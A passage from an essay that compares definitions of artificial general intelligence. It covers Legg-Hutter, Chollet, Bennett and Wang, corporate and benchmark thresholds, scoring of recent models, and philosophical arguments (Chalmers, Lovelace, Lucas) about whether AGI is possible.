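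A more serious difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, or, technically, on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs it. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist gets 0.6 in each.

| | Weight at first | Weight after the swap | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
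|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score at first** | | | **0.25** | **0.244** |
| **Score after the swap** | | | **0.125** | **0.244** |

At first the specialist is slightly more intelligent than the generalist, because A carries more than half of the total weight. Now suppose someone describes the environments in another language, in which A takes 3 bits and B takes 2. Although the agents and environments haven't changed, the specialist's score falls to 0.125, and the generalist is now almost twice as intelligent.

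By a well-known theorem, changing the language can lengthen the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This hardly matters for a string that needs a million bits. But the simplest environments dominate the Legg-Hutter measure, and a few bits matter a great deal for them, because ten additional bits make an environment's weight about a thousand times smaller.

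Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents ranked. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as both the old and new reference machines were simple. The example partly supports this, since the generalist's score didn't change. But they had no agreed way of identifying the simplest reference machine.

Hutter later helped make the objection much stronger. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky or malicious choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave very badly, and they called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". They also undermined a more modest claim for AIXI, that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, by showing that this is true of every agent, including one that never does anything. They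 still thought AIXI might serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a chosen reference machine.

Some critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but objects to using Occam's razor to justify the formula. If the world is not especially likely to follow simple patterns, an agent that expects them has no general advantage.

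### Efficiency in acquiring skills

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that measuring performance is the wrong approach. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. What shows intelligence is how little of either a system needs. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalize. In outline, his formula is

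intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected (generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

The value of a task is how much people care about it. Chollet measures the quantities in the fraction against the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system had before training. Experience is the relevant information it received during training that was new to it. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution supplied by neither the system's starting state nor the simplest perfect solution to its training examples. The expectation averages over the courses of training a system might go through, and a course that doesn't lead to the required skill adds nothing.

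Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.4 and the other 0.9. The fraction is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 for the faster learner and 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 for the slower one, so the faster learner is twice as intelligent on this task.

Chollet ties intelligence to a range of tasks because he thinks human intelligence is specialized too. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. He also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, by which all methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter had already answered that the theorem doesn't apply to them, because they don't weight environments evenly. They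 are right, but the theorem still shows that some preference among problems is necessary. Legg and Hutter base theirs on simplicity, while Chollet openly bases his on human interests.

Ordinary usage gives this definition some support. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that people call children gifted more for learning fast than for being "walking encyclopedias". But a speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, while accepting that it is a sign of it.

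It is also unclear whether a system that has finished learning still counts as intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which measures learning efficiency by the energy a system uses, warns that a trained system at rest has zero efficiency but not zero intelligence. In Chollet's terms, intelligence belongs to the process that produces a skill, not to the skill itself. LLMs are hard to place in this scheme because they are products of training but can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to the model itself.

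### Bennett's reply: software has no intelligence of its own

Chollet measures information with Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter also use, so his definition also depends on a reference machine. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) argues that both definitions run into trouble because they mistakenly treat intelligence as a property of software. A program does nothing until a computer runs it, and whether it succeeds depends on the world around the computer, including the people who judge the results. If the computer or the world changes, a program that used to succeed can fail, even though the program itself is the same.

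Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism". Descartes thought that a gland in the brain connected the mind to the body, and Bennett says that AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. He therefore prefers Wang's idea of adaptation to the search for a better reference machine. He has tried to make that idea exact by describing software, hardware and environment as a single system. By his definition, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more.

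This removes the problem in the earlier example, since complexity no longer affects the ranking. But the ranking now depends on how much reward counts as completing a task. If 0.5 is enough, the generalist completes all three tasks and the specialist only one, so the generalist is more adaptable. If 0.9 is required, the specialist completes one task and the generalist none, so the ranking reverses. And when each of two systems can do something the other can't, Bennett's rule doesn't rank them. The rule therefore doesn't place all systems on a single scale, which seems consistent with Wang's view.

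Bennett also tested whether a learner generalizes better by choosing the simplest rule that fits its examples or the least restrictive one. On binary arithmetic problems, choosing the least restrictive rule improved the rate of generalization by 110 to 500 percent. This is evidence against relying on Occam's razor alone, though an AGI would face a much wider range of problems than binary arithmetic.

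### A machine that looks everything up

A thought experiment shows how much the definitions differ. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Suppose a machine had a similar table covering every situation in a very wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter would call this machine highly intelligent because it succeeds, and they say they don't care how. It has almost no intelligence by Chollet's definition, because all its answers were built in from the start, and none by Wang's, because it never adapts and never lacks an answer.

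Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence shouldn't include limits on resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against giving systems higher scores for using fewer resources, but Wang mainly requires that a system be able to cope with limited resources. He answers that all the intelligence tests he knows of have time limits, and that people don't usually admire someone for trying every possibility in turn, which is basically what AIXI does. He also makes a weaker objection, that an agent's actions in Legg and Hutter's framework can change its rewards but not its environment. In fact, what the agent observes next can depend on everything it has done, and only the rules of the environment stay fixed.

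Wang praises the Legg-Hutter definition as exact and simple, but faults it for departing from common usage and giving researchers too little guidance. His own definition has roughly the opposite strengths. It has guided the design of a working system, but it leaves much room for argument about whether a particular machine is adapting. Chollet's definition is exact in theory and the least simple of the three. He presents it as useful for building better tests, not as the one true definition.

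All three define intelligence, but a definition of AGI also needs a threshold. The Legg-Hutter measure doesn't specify a score at which an agent becomes an AGI, and it has no human score for comparison. Chollet suggests comparing machines with people on tasks that people can do, with both starting from similar knowledge. Bennett's threshold is a machine that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a machine would have to plan its own experiments and balance learning more against using what it already knows.

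## What AGI is: definitions by measured performance

Companies, forecasters and test designers usually set a threshold for AGI by comparing what machines and people can do, regardless of how either works internally. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three companies' definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google defines it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft defines it as the point at which an AI can match humans at all tasks. Forecasters use similar wording. Sarma and colleagues count a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, so matching humans meets their threshold but not OpenAI's.

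Small differences in wording can change whether a machine counts as AGI. A machine that equaled people at most desk work but couldn't make a bed might meet Google's definition. It would fail Microsoft's and probably OpenAI's. None of the three companies specifies which humans it means. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person or an average of everyone.

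### Work, wages and profits

The word "most" in OpenAI's charter could mean most jobs or most wages. In a town with 60 care workers who earn $20,000 a year and 40 programmers who earn $100,000, a machine that can only program could do 40 percent of the jobs, but those jobs account for 77 percent of the wages. The machine could therefore do "most" of the town's valuable work if it is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by jobs.

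Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, had arrived once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The programming machine would meet this threshold in the imaginary town, although most of the residents would still be doing work that no machine could do.

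Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. The number mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so each company had a financial interest in when the threshold was met. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has also earned billions without being intelligent. This test could also miss a very capable system if a price war kept it from making a profit. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said the term no longer triggers anything in a contract.

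### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) replaced the single threshold with a series of levels and rated a system's performance separately from its generality. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled adult, and a "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A chess program can therefore be Virtuoso without being general. In 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, Competent AGI is closest to what most people had meant by the term, and no public system had reached it.

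The ladder came without a set of tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out to supply one in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Shane Legg worked on both papers. The 2026 paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

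Testers would give an AI system private tasks for each of the ten faculties, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, but Burnell and colleagues don't say that it would be AGI. They want more scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty before anyone draws a conclusion.

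The comparison group has also changed. The 2023 levels used adults who had the relevant skill, while the new sample would represent all adults who had finished secondary school. This makes a large difference for specialized work, because a model could know more law than half of all adults and still know less than almost any lawyer.

The paper's only profiles are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues found that existing tests leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and that many good tests are public, so the answers may be in models' training data. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which introduced the framework, also announced a competition to build the missing tests.

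### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues do set a threshold. To count as AGI, a system must at least equal a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. They score systems from 0 to 100, where 100 means AGI, by testing ten abilities worth ten points each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental test results tend to rise and fall together. Each ability's points are divided among smaller tests. The points for storing long-term memories, for example, depend on tasks such as summarizing the end of a story that the user shared the day before.

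| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

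People grade the answers by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything tested, rather than someone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably score below 100, although nobody doubts that they have general intelligence.

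The psychological theory is well supported for people, but that doesn't show it suits machines. People who do well on one ability tend to do well on the others, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories.

This unevenness makes the total hard to interpret. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight, because retaining new information is essential to intelligence and speed is not. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, warning that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten results along with the total.

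Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten results but changes how they are combined. Where *s* stands for the score on each of *n* abilities, his formula is

AGI(p) = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and a lower p penalizes low scores more. Suppose one machine scores 100 and 0 on two abilities, and another scores 50 and 50. Both average 50. With p = ½, the uneven machine gets (½ × √100 + ½ × √0)² = 25, while the even one still gets 50. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and the uneven machine scores 0.

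Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score falls from 58, the total he used, to 24, and GPT-4's falls from 27 to 7. He finds it encouraging that 24 is close to the scores of about 10 and 18 percent that versions of GPT-5 got on a hard set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance. His range for p is also a choice, just as equal weights are. His more useful result is from a simulation that raised GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0 to 30 percent. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but his measure rose substantially. A developer who wanted a higher score would therefore work on memory first.

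### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how far these standards can diverge. The top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. When the tier was launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

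The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is how often judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic reported scores of about 21 percent for Astra and 41.3 percent for its own Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The best agent a year earlier scored 2.5 percent.

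The same model solved nearly all of the research-level mathematics problems but fell short on about four in five freelance jobs. A likely reason is that a mathematics problem is fully specified and has a definite answer, while a client's project may involve many files, judgments of taste and a long series of steps, where a mistake at any step can spoil the result.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Main reason |
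|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | It falls short of professionals on most of the freelance projects |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" (2023) | Probably not | It is far above the median in mathematics but below it on long projects |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties (2026) | Unknown | Nobody has published its profile |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unknown, but doubtful | It would need full marks for long-term memory |
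| Legg's "minimal AGI" | No, in Legg's view | He still treats it as something to come |
| Hassabis's full human range | No, in Hassabis's view | He expects it to take several more years |

Current models most clearly fall short of the definition in OpenAI's charter. The freelance index is an easier test than the charter because it leaves out nursing, building and all other physical work, and counts a tie as a success, yet even Claude Fable 5.2 scored below half. Models are closer to meeting the definition of "Competent AGI". Two equally good professionals would each do at least as well as the other about half the time, so a score near 50 percent would suggest the level of a typical professional on this kind of project, and Fable's score is not far below that.

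The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. If Astra also scored zero for storing memories, its total couldn't exceed 90. The two frameworks differ on how to score a model whose developer lets it save notes in a file and read them the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including such tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of workarounds that compensate for a missing ability, such as very long prompts or database searches, and might not give the notes full credit.

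A similar choice changed one of Astra's published results. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an agent has to work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organizers' standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both scores are far higher than those of the earlier models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which each scored less than half a percent according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

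Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. This is a lower bar than Hendrycks's definition, which requires mastery of every test, but it still rules out large gaps in ability. In November 2026, almost three months after Astra's release, Legg was still estimating the chance that minimal AGI would arrive before 2028.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the most original scientists. According to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026), he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test would apply to a way of building AI rather than to any model now in use. Astra, for example, can't take it because it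 learned about general relativity in training.

Current systems come closest to Hassabis's standard in mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. But according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Hassabis's test also requires thinking of a new theory, which is different from proving an old conjecture.

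### The claim that AGI already exists

The most careful case that AGI has arrived is a February 2026 commentary in *Nature* by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we don't need one to tell that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

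*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarizes Chen and colleagues' argument and prints replies. People judge each other to be intelligent by what they say and do, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines. They argue that current models converse well enough to pass the Turing test and match human experts at some tasks, which is more than anyone demands of an ordinary person.

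Chen and colleagues also argue that several supposed requirements are unnecessary. A model that acts only when asked could still be intelligent, they argue, like an oracle that answers every question correctly but never speaks first. They also say that intelligence doesn't require fast learning, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet would reject this last argument, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

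The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that behavior is evidence of intelligence only against a background of other knowledge. A shopper can recognize an apple at a glance, but should look more closely in a shop known to sell wax fruit. People know that other people have brains like theirs, while engineers built LLMs to produce humanlike text, so asking for more evidence from an LLM isn't bias. Maudlin is right about this, but his argument shows only that more evidence is needed, not that behavioral evidence could never be enough. He goes further and says that output alone could never convince him, because a gigantic lookup table like Block's could produce the same output.

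Daniel Story pointed to a tension in Chen and colleagues' definition. They call requiring a body a human-centered prejudice, but they define general intelligence by what humans can do, and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. An alien without a body might be highly intelligent and still not meet their definition.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* raises another problem, that test scores reflect exposure as well as ability. An intelligent person who has never studied Portuguese will fail a Portuguese exam, and a model may pass an exam because the questions were in its training data. This is a serious objection to many benchmarks, but a weaker one to tests that require new mathematical results, because no model could have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had yet found.

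The weakest part of Chen and colleagues' claim is "almost all". When they made it, the best published result on the Remote Labor Index was probably below 10%, and most of the projects in that index were cognitive work. Later models have brought the claim closer to the truth. It is now reasonable to accept it if "cognitive tasks" means questions and short problems, but there is good reason not to if the term also covers projects that take days or learning a job over several months.

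*Turing cycles (2026)* objects that the commentary shifts from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI, though the two can differ. Most ten-year-olds have general intelligence, but they would fail many definitions of AGI because they couldn't do most paid work.

Brockman's statements about Astra are harder to assess because he gave no definition. In Siegler's account, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, suggests more charitably that Brockman may have meant that people will look back on Astra as the start of an era, much as the smartphone era began with phones that lacked many of today's features. Bauschard himself calls the model "proto-AGI" because the public evidence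 doesn't show that it is superior at most economically valuable work.

### Whether more evidence could settle it

Better tests may not end these disputes. In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, over which competent speakers disagree without end because they use the words to praise things as well as describe them. Aguilera Briones argues that AGI resembles these concepts because calling a machine intelligent partly expresses approval, people rank the many components of intelligence differently, and rival groups know that others use the term in other ways. He therefore predicts that new evidence about capabilities won't end the disagreement by itself.

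He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether people who disagree about what AGI is share a model example. The human mind is the obvious candidate. Chen and colleagues treat it as the standard case of general intelligence, but Chollet thinks human intelligence is specialized too.

The argument over Astra fits the prediction but doesn't yet confirm it. The evidence is mixed, and people would disagree about mixed evidence even if the prediction were wrong. A better test will come if some system satisfies even the most demanding performance definitions. If most critics then accept that it is AGI, the concept was less contested than Aguilera Briones thinks.

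People can also settle a word's meaning by agreement. Astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" in 2006, and their work continued even though many people still regret Pluto's exclusion. Aguilera Briones doubts that a convention would be enough for AGI, because the definition can affect company valuations and when regulation starts. He adds that a company's definition is less suitable as a public standard if the company profits from it, like a safety rule written by the firm that has to follow it, though the profit doesn't make the definition false.

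### No generality without a list of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the usual one-sentence definitions don't identify a definite property. "Human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. "Can solve any problem" is impossible if it includes problems that no algorithm can solve, and if those are left out, the definition depends entirely on which problems remain. "Can learn anything" conflicts with the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet also cites.

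Majumdar's alternative is to call a system AGI only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. In the simplest version, a system's generality is its average score when someone draws tasks at random:

G(A) = Σ (probability of task τ) × (score of system A on τ within the budget)

Astra's overall score depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to different tasks. Suppose 90 percent of tasks are like those in FrontierMath's top tier and 10 percent are like those in the Remote Labor Index. Treating the two success rates as scores gives 0.9 × 97.6 + 0.1 × 21, or about 90. With the proportions reversed, the same model gets about 29. Neither mixture is the correct one, so nobody can say how general Astra is without choosing a mixture. The Legg-Hutter measure involves the same kind of choice,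 since it gives simpler environments more weight.

He also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mixture of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. How worrying this is depends on what counts as small. If testers replace one task in a hundred with one the system can't do at all, its average score falls by at most one percentage point, so it loses its status only if it was already very close to the threshold. If they change every task slightly, for instance by rewording the questions, a system that relied on memorized answers could fail most of them. This second kind of change is a real danger, and testers can check for it by rewording their questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

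Majumdar's last result is that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This does not rule out good evidence about a particular system. Similarly, no program can decide for every possible program whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do.

His central point still holds, and it affects some definitions more than others. Microsoft's "all tasks" gives a tester almost no guidance. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid much of the problem by naming their tasks and weights, but their definition looks more arbitrary as a result.

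### Whether AGI should be the goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that researchers should pursue more specific goals instead of AGI and say whose interests those goals serve. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* argues that performance definitions, such as outperforming most workers, don't show engineers what to build.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* proposes an intermediate goal in place of AGI: a system that needs no settings chosen by people, such as the number of layers in a network or the speed at which it learns. Anyone can count settings, but a system with none could still be useless, so the definition also requires competitive performance across "a diverse distribution of tasks". Someone then has to decide which tasks count as diverse, which is the same problem that made AGI vague.

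A vague goal can still be useful. Doctors work toward health without agreeing on how fit a person must be to count as healthy, because they usually agree on what would make a patient healthier. Similarly, researchers who define AGI differently can agree that GPT-5's inability to store new memories was a serious weakness. Scores from an attempt to define AGI exposed that weakness. Performance definitions can therefore give engineers some guidance, despite the charge that they give none. They can reveal that an ability such as memory is missing, even if they may not show how to build it.

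Sarma and colleagues defend the term's use in planning on similar grounds. Governments can prepare for very capable AI without agreeing on exactly what AGI is, just as military planners prepare for a crisis without agreeing on how likely it is. This works less well when a decision depends on whether the threshold has been crossed, so they recommend observable triggers for such decisions, such as an AI system finishing a several-week software project by itself, or AI doing more than half of AI research.

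## Whether AGI is possible in principle

Under any definition of AGI, a proof that no machine could meet it would end the search for a way to build one. Wang notes that some people claim to have such a proof, but he concludes in his IIIM essay that none of their arguments succeeds. Each argument is easier to judge once it is clear what kind of impossibility it concerns.

AGI is possible in principle if it is both logically and physically possible. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, so a triangle with four sides is logically impossible. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature also allow it. A spaceship that outruns light involves no contradiction, but relativity appears to forbid it. A bridge across the Atlantic is possible in principle because it breaks no law of nature, but it isn't practically possible because nobody could pay for it.

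The answer also depends on what "machine" covers. Proving that no digital computer could be intelligent would not prove that people could never build anything intelligent. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) found similar confusions in debates about whether computers could be conscious. They distinguish arguments that computation alone doesn't produce consciousness, arguments that a digital system would have practical difficulty achieving it, and arguments that no digital system ever could. The same distinctions are useful for intelligence.

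### Chalmers's argument from the brain

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a positive argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "before long" he means within centuries. Emulating a brain means simulating its inner workings closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behavior. A disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could prevent AI from being built, so his conclusion is compatible with people deciding not to build it.

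In the first premise, a machine is a system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and biologists have found no sign that the brain is an exception. Anyone who rejects the premise has to hold that something nonphysical changes what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this strong version of it. He admits that the matter isn't entirely settled. Even if something nonphysical does affect the brain, people might be able to simulate or reproduce its influence.

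The second premise requires that computers can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy. Turing (1950) had already answered one doubt about this. A digital computer moves between separate states, while nerve signals vary continuously, and a small error in the size of one signal may greatly change what follows. Turing replied that the computer only has to behave in the same sort of way as the other system, without predicting exactly what it will do. Suppose an analog machine gives slightly inexact values for π. A digital computer could imitate it by picking a number between 3.12 and 3.16 at random, with a 55 percent chance of 3.14, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two apart. Similarly, a weather model can produce realistic storms even though it can't predict next month's.

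A more serious doubt is whether the brain depends on a process that no computer can calculate. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks it does, for mathematical reasons. The phrase "before long" also goes beyond the question of what is possible in principle, since the timing depends on how much detail an emulation needs and whether anyone could record it.

The third premise seems almost true by definition, because an emulation reproduces behavior. One objection is that the emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behavior, which is acceptable if AGI is defined by performance but not if it requires understanding. He also thinks that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the brain's understanding and consciousness.

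Even if all three premises are true, they show that AGI is possible only under some definitions. An emulation of an average adult would meet Wang's definition, because it would keep learning with limited knowledge and time. But it would not meet OpenAI's, which requires outperforming people, or Hassabis's, which includes the abilities of the most original scientists. Chalmers acknowledges that making an emulation more accurate won't keep increasing its intelligence, although emulated brains could run on faster hardware or work in large groups.

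Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed enormous luck. That is hard to rule out, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was. But luck affects only how hard intelligence is to produce, and if evolution produced it by physical means, it is physically possible.

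Neither argument implies that AI will come soon. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

### Lovelace: computers only do what people program them to do

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Wang's IIIM essay gives a modern version of the argument: intelligence requires originality, creativity and autonomy, but computers act only according to predetermined programs, so they can't be intelligent. If this argument were sound, an intelligent computer would be a contradiction in terms, however powerful its hardware.

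One of Turing's weaker replies was that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees at once everything that follows from what they know. This is true, but it doesn't show that machines are creative, since dice surprise people too. He also doubted that people meet the standard themselves, since a person's original work may have developed from what a teacher taught them.

His best reply concerns learning. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He had tried this on a simple machine, using rewards and punishments, without much success. He predicted that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it would be odd to insist that the machine did only what its teacher had ordered. The rules by which it learned would stay the same, but the rules it had learned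 could change, much as Congress can change ordinary laws without changing the Constitution.

Wang argues in the IIIM essay that the two premises describe a computer at different levels. Its low-level steps are programmed, but its response to a problem can also depend on its history and the current context. Suppose a system answers a question, reads a book, and then answers the same question differently. Nobody programmed the second answer, even though a program controlled every step that led to it. Wang concedes that the objection applies to conventional software, in which a single program handles each type of problem in a fixed way. It doesn't apply to a system like NARS, which combines its small steps anew for each problem.

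This reply shows only that a programmed machine could be original. Recent mathematics provides better evidence that some machines are. AI systems have helped to prove results that no person had proved before, so nobody could have given them the proofs in advance. Someone can still question how autonomous these systems are, since people choose which problems the systems work on.

### Lucas and Penrose: what Gödel's theorem implies about minds

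A formal system consists of axioms and fixed rules for deriving other statements from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He showed how to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "This sentence is unprovable in the system." If the system could prove G, it could also prove that G is provable, which would contradict G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

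The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are those that some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it can't produce that system's G.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
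4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Engineers could add G to the machine's axioms, but they would then have a different machine with a different G. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies a machine and he then finds a statement it can't produce. Turing had already answered this kind of argument, arguing that people often make mistakes too and that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas replied, reasonably, that he was claiming only that no single machine is equivalent to a mind, not that minds are superior to all machines.

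The weak point is the third step. Gödel proved only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well. To assert G itself, a person has to know that the system is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* considers it highly implausible that people can always tell whether a system is consistent, and reports a wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail.

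Lucas anticipated the difficulty. He granted that people contradict themselves, but pointed out that they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, while an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement. He also thought that people have to assume their own consistency to think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* answers that people might have to assume this and still be wrong, because their beliefs could contain a contradiction too deep for them to notice. Lucas himself mentions an example, the everyday idea of a set, which seemed sound until logicians found that it led to contradictions.

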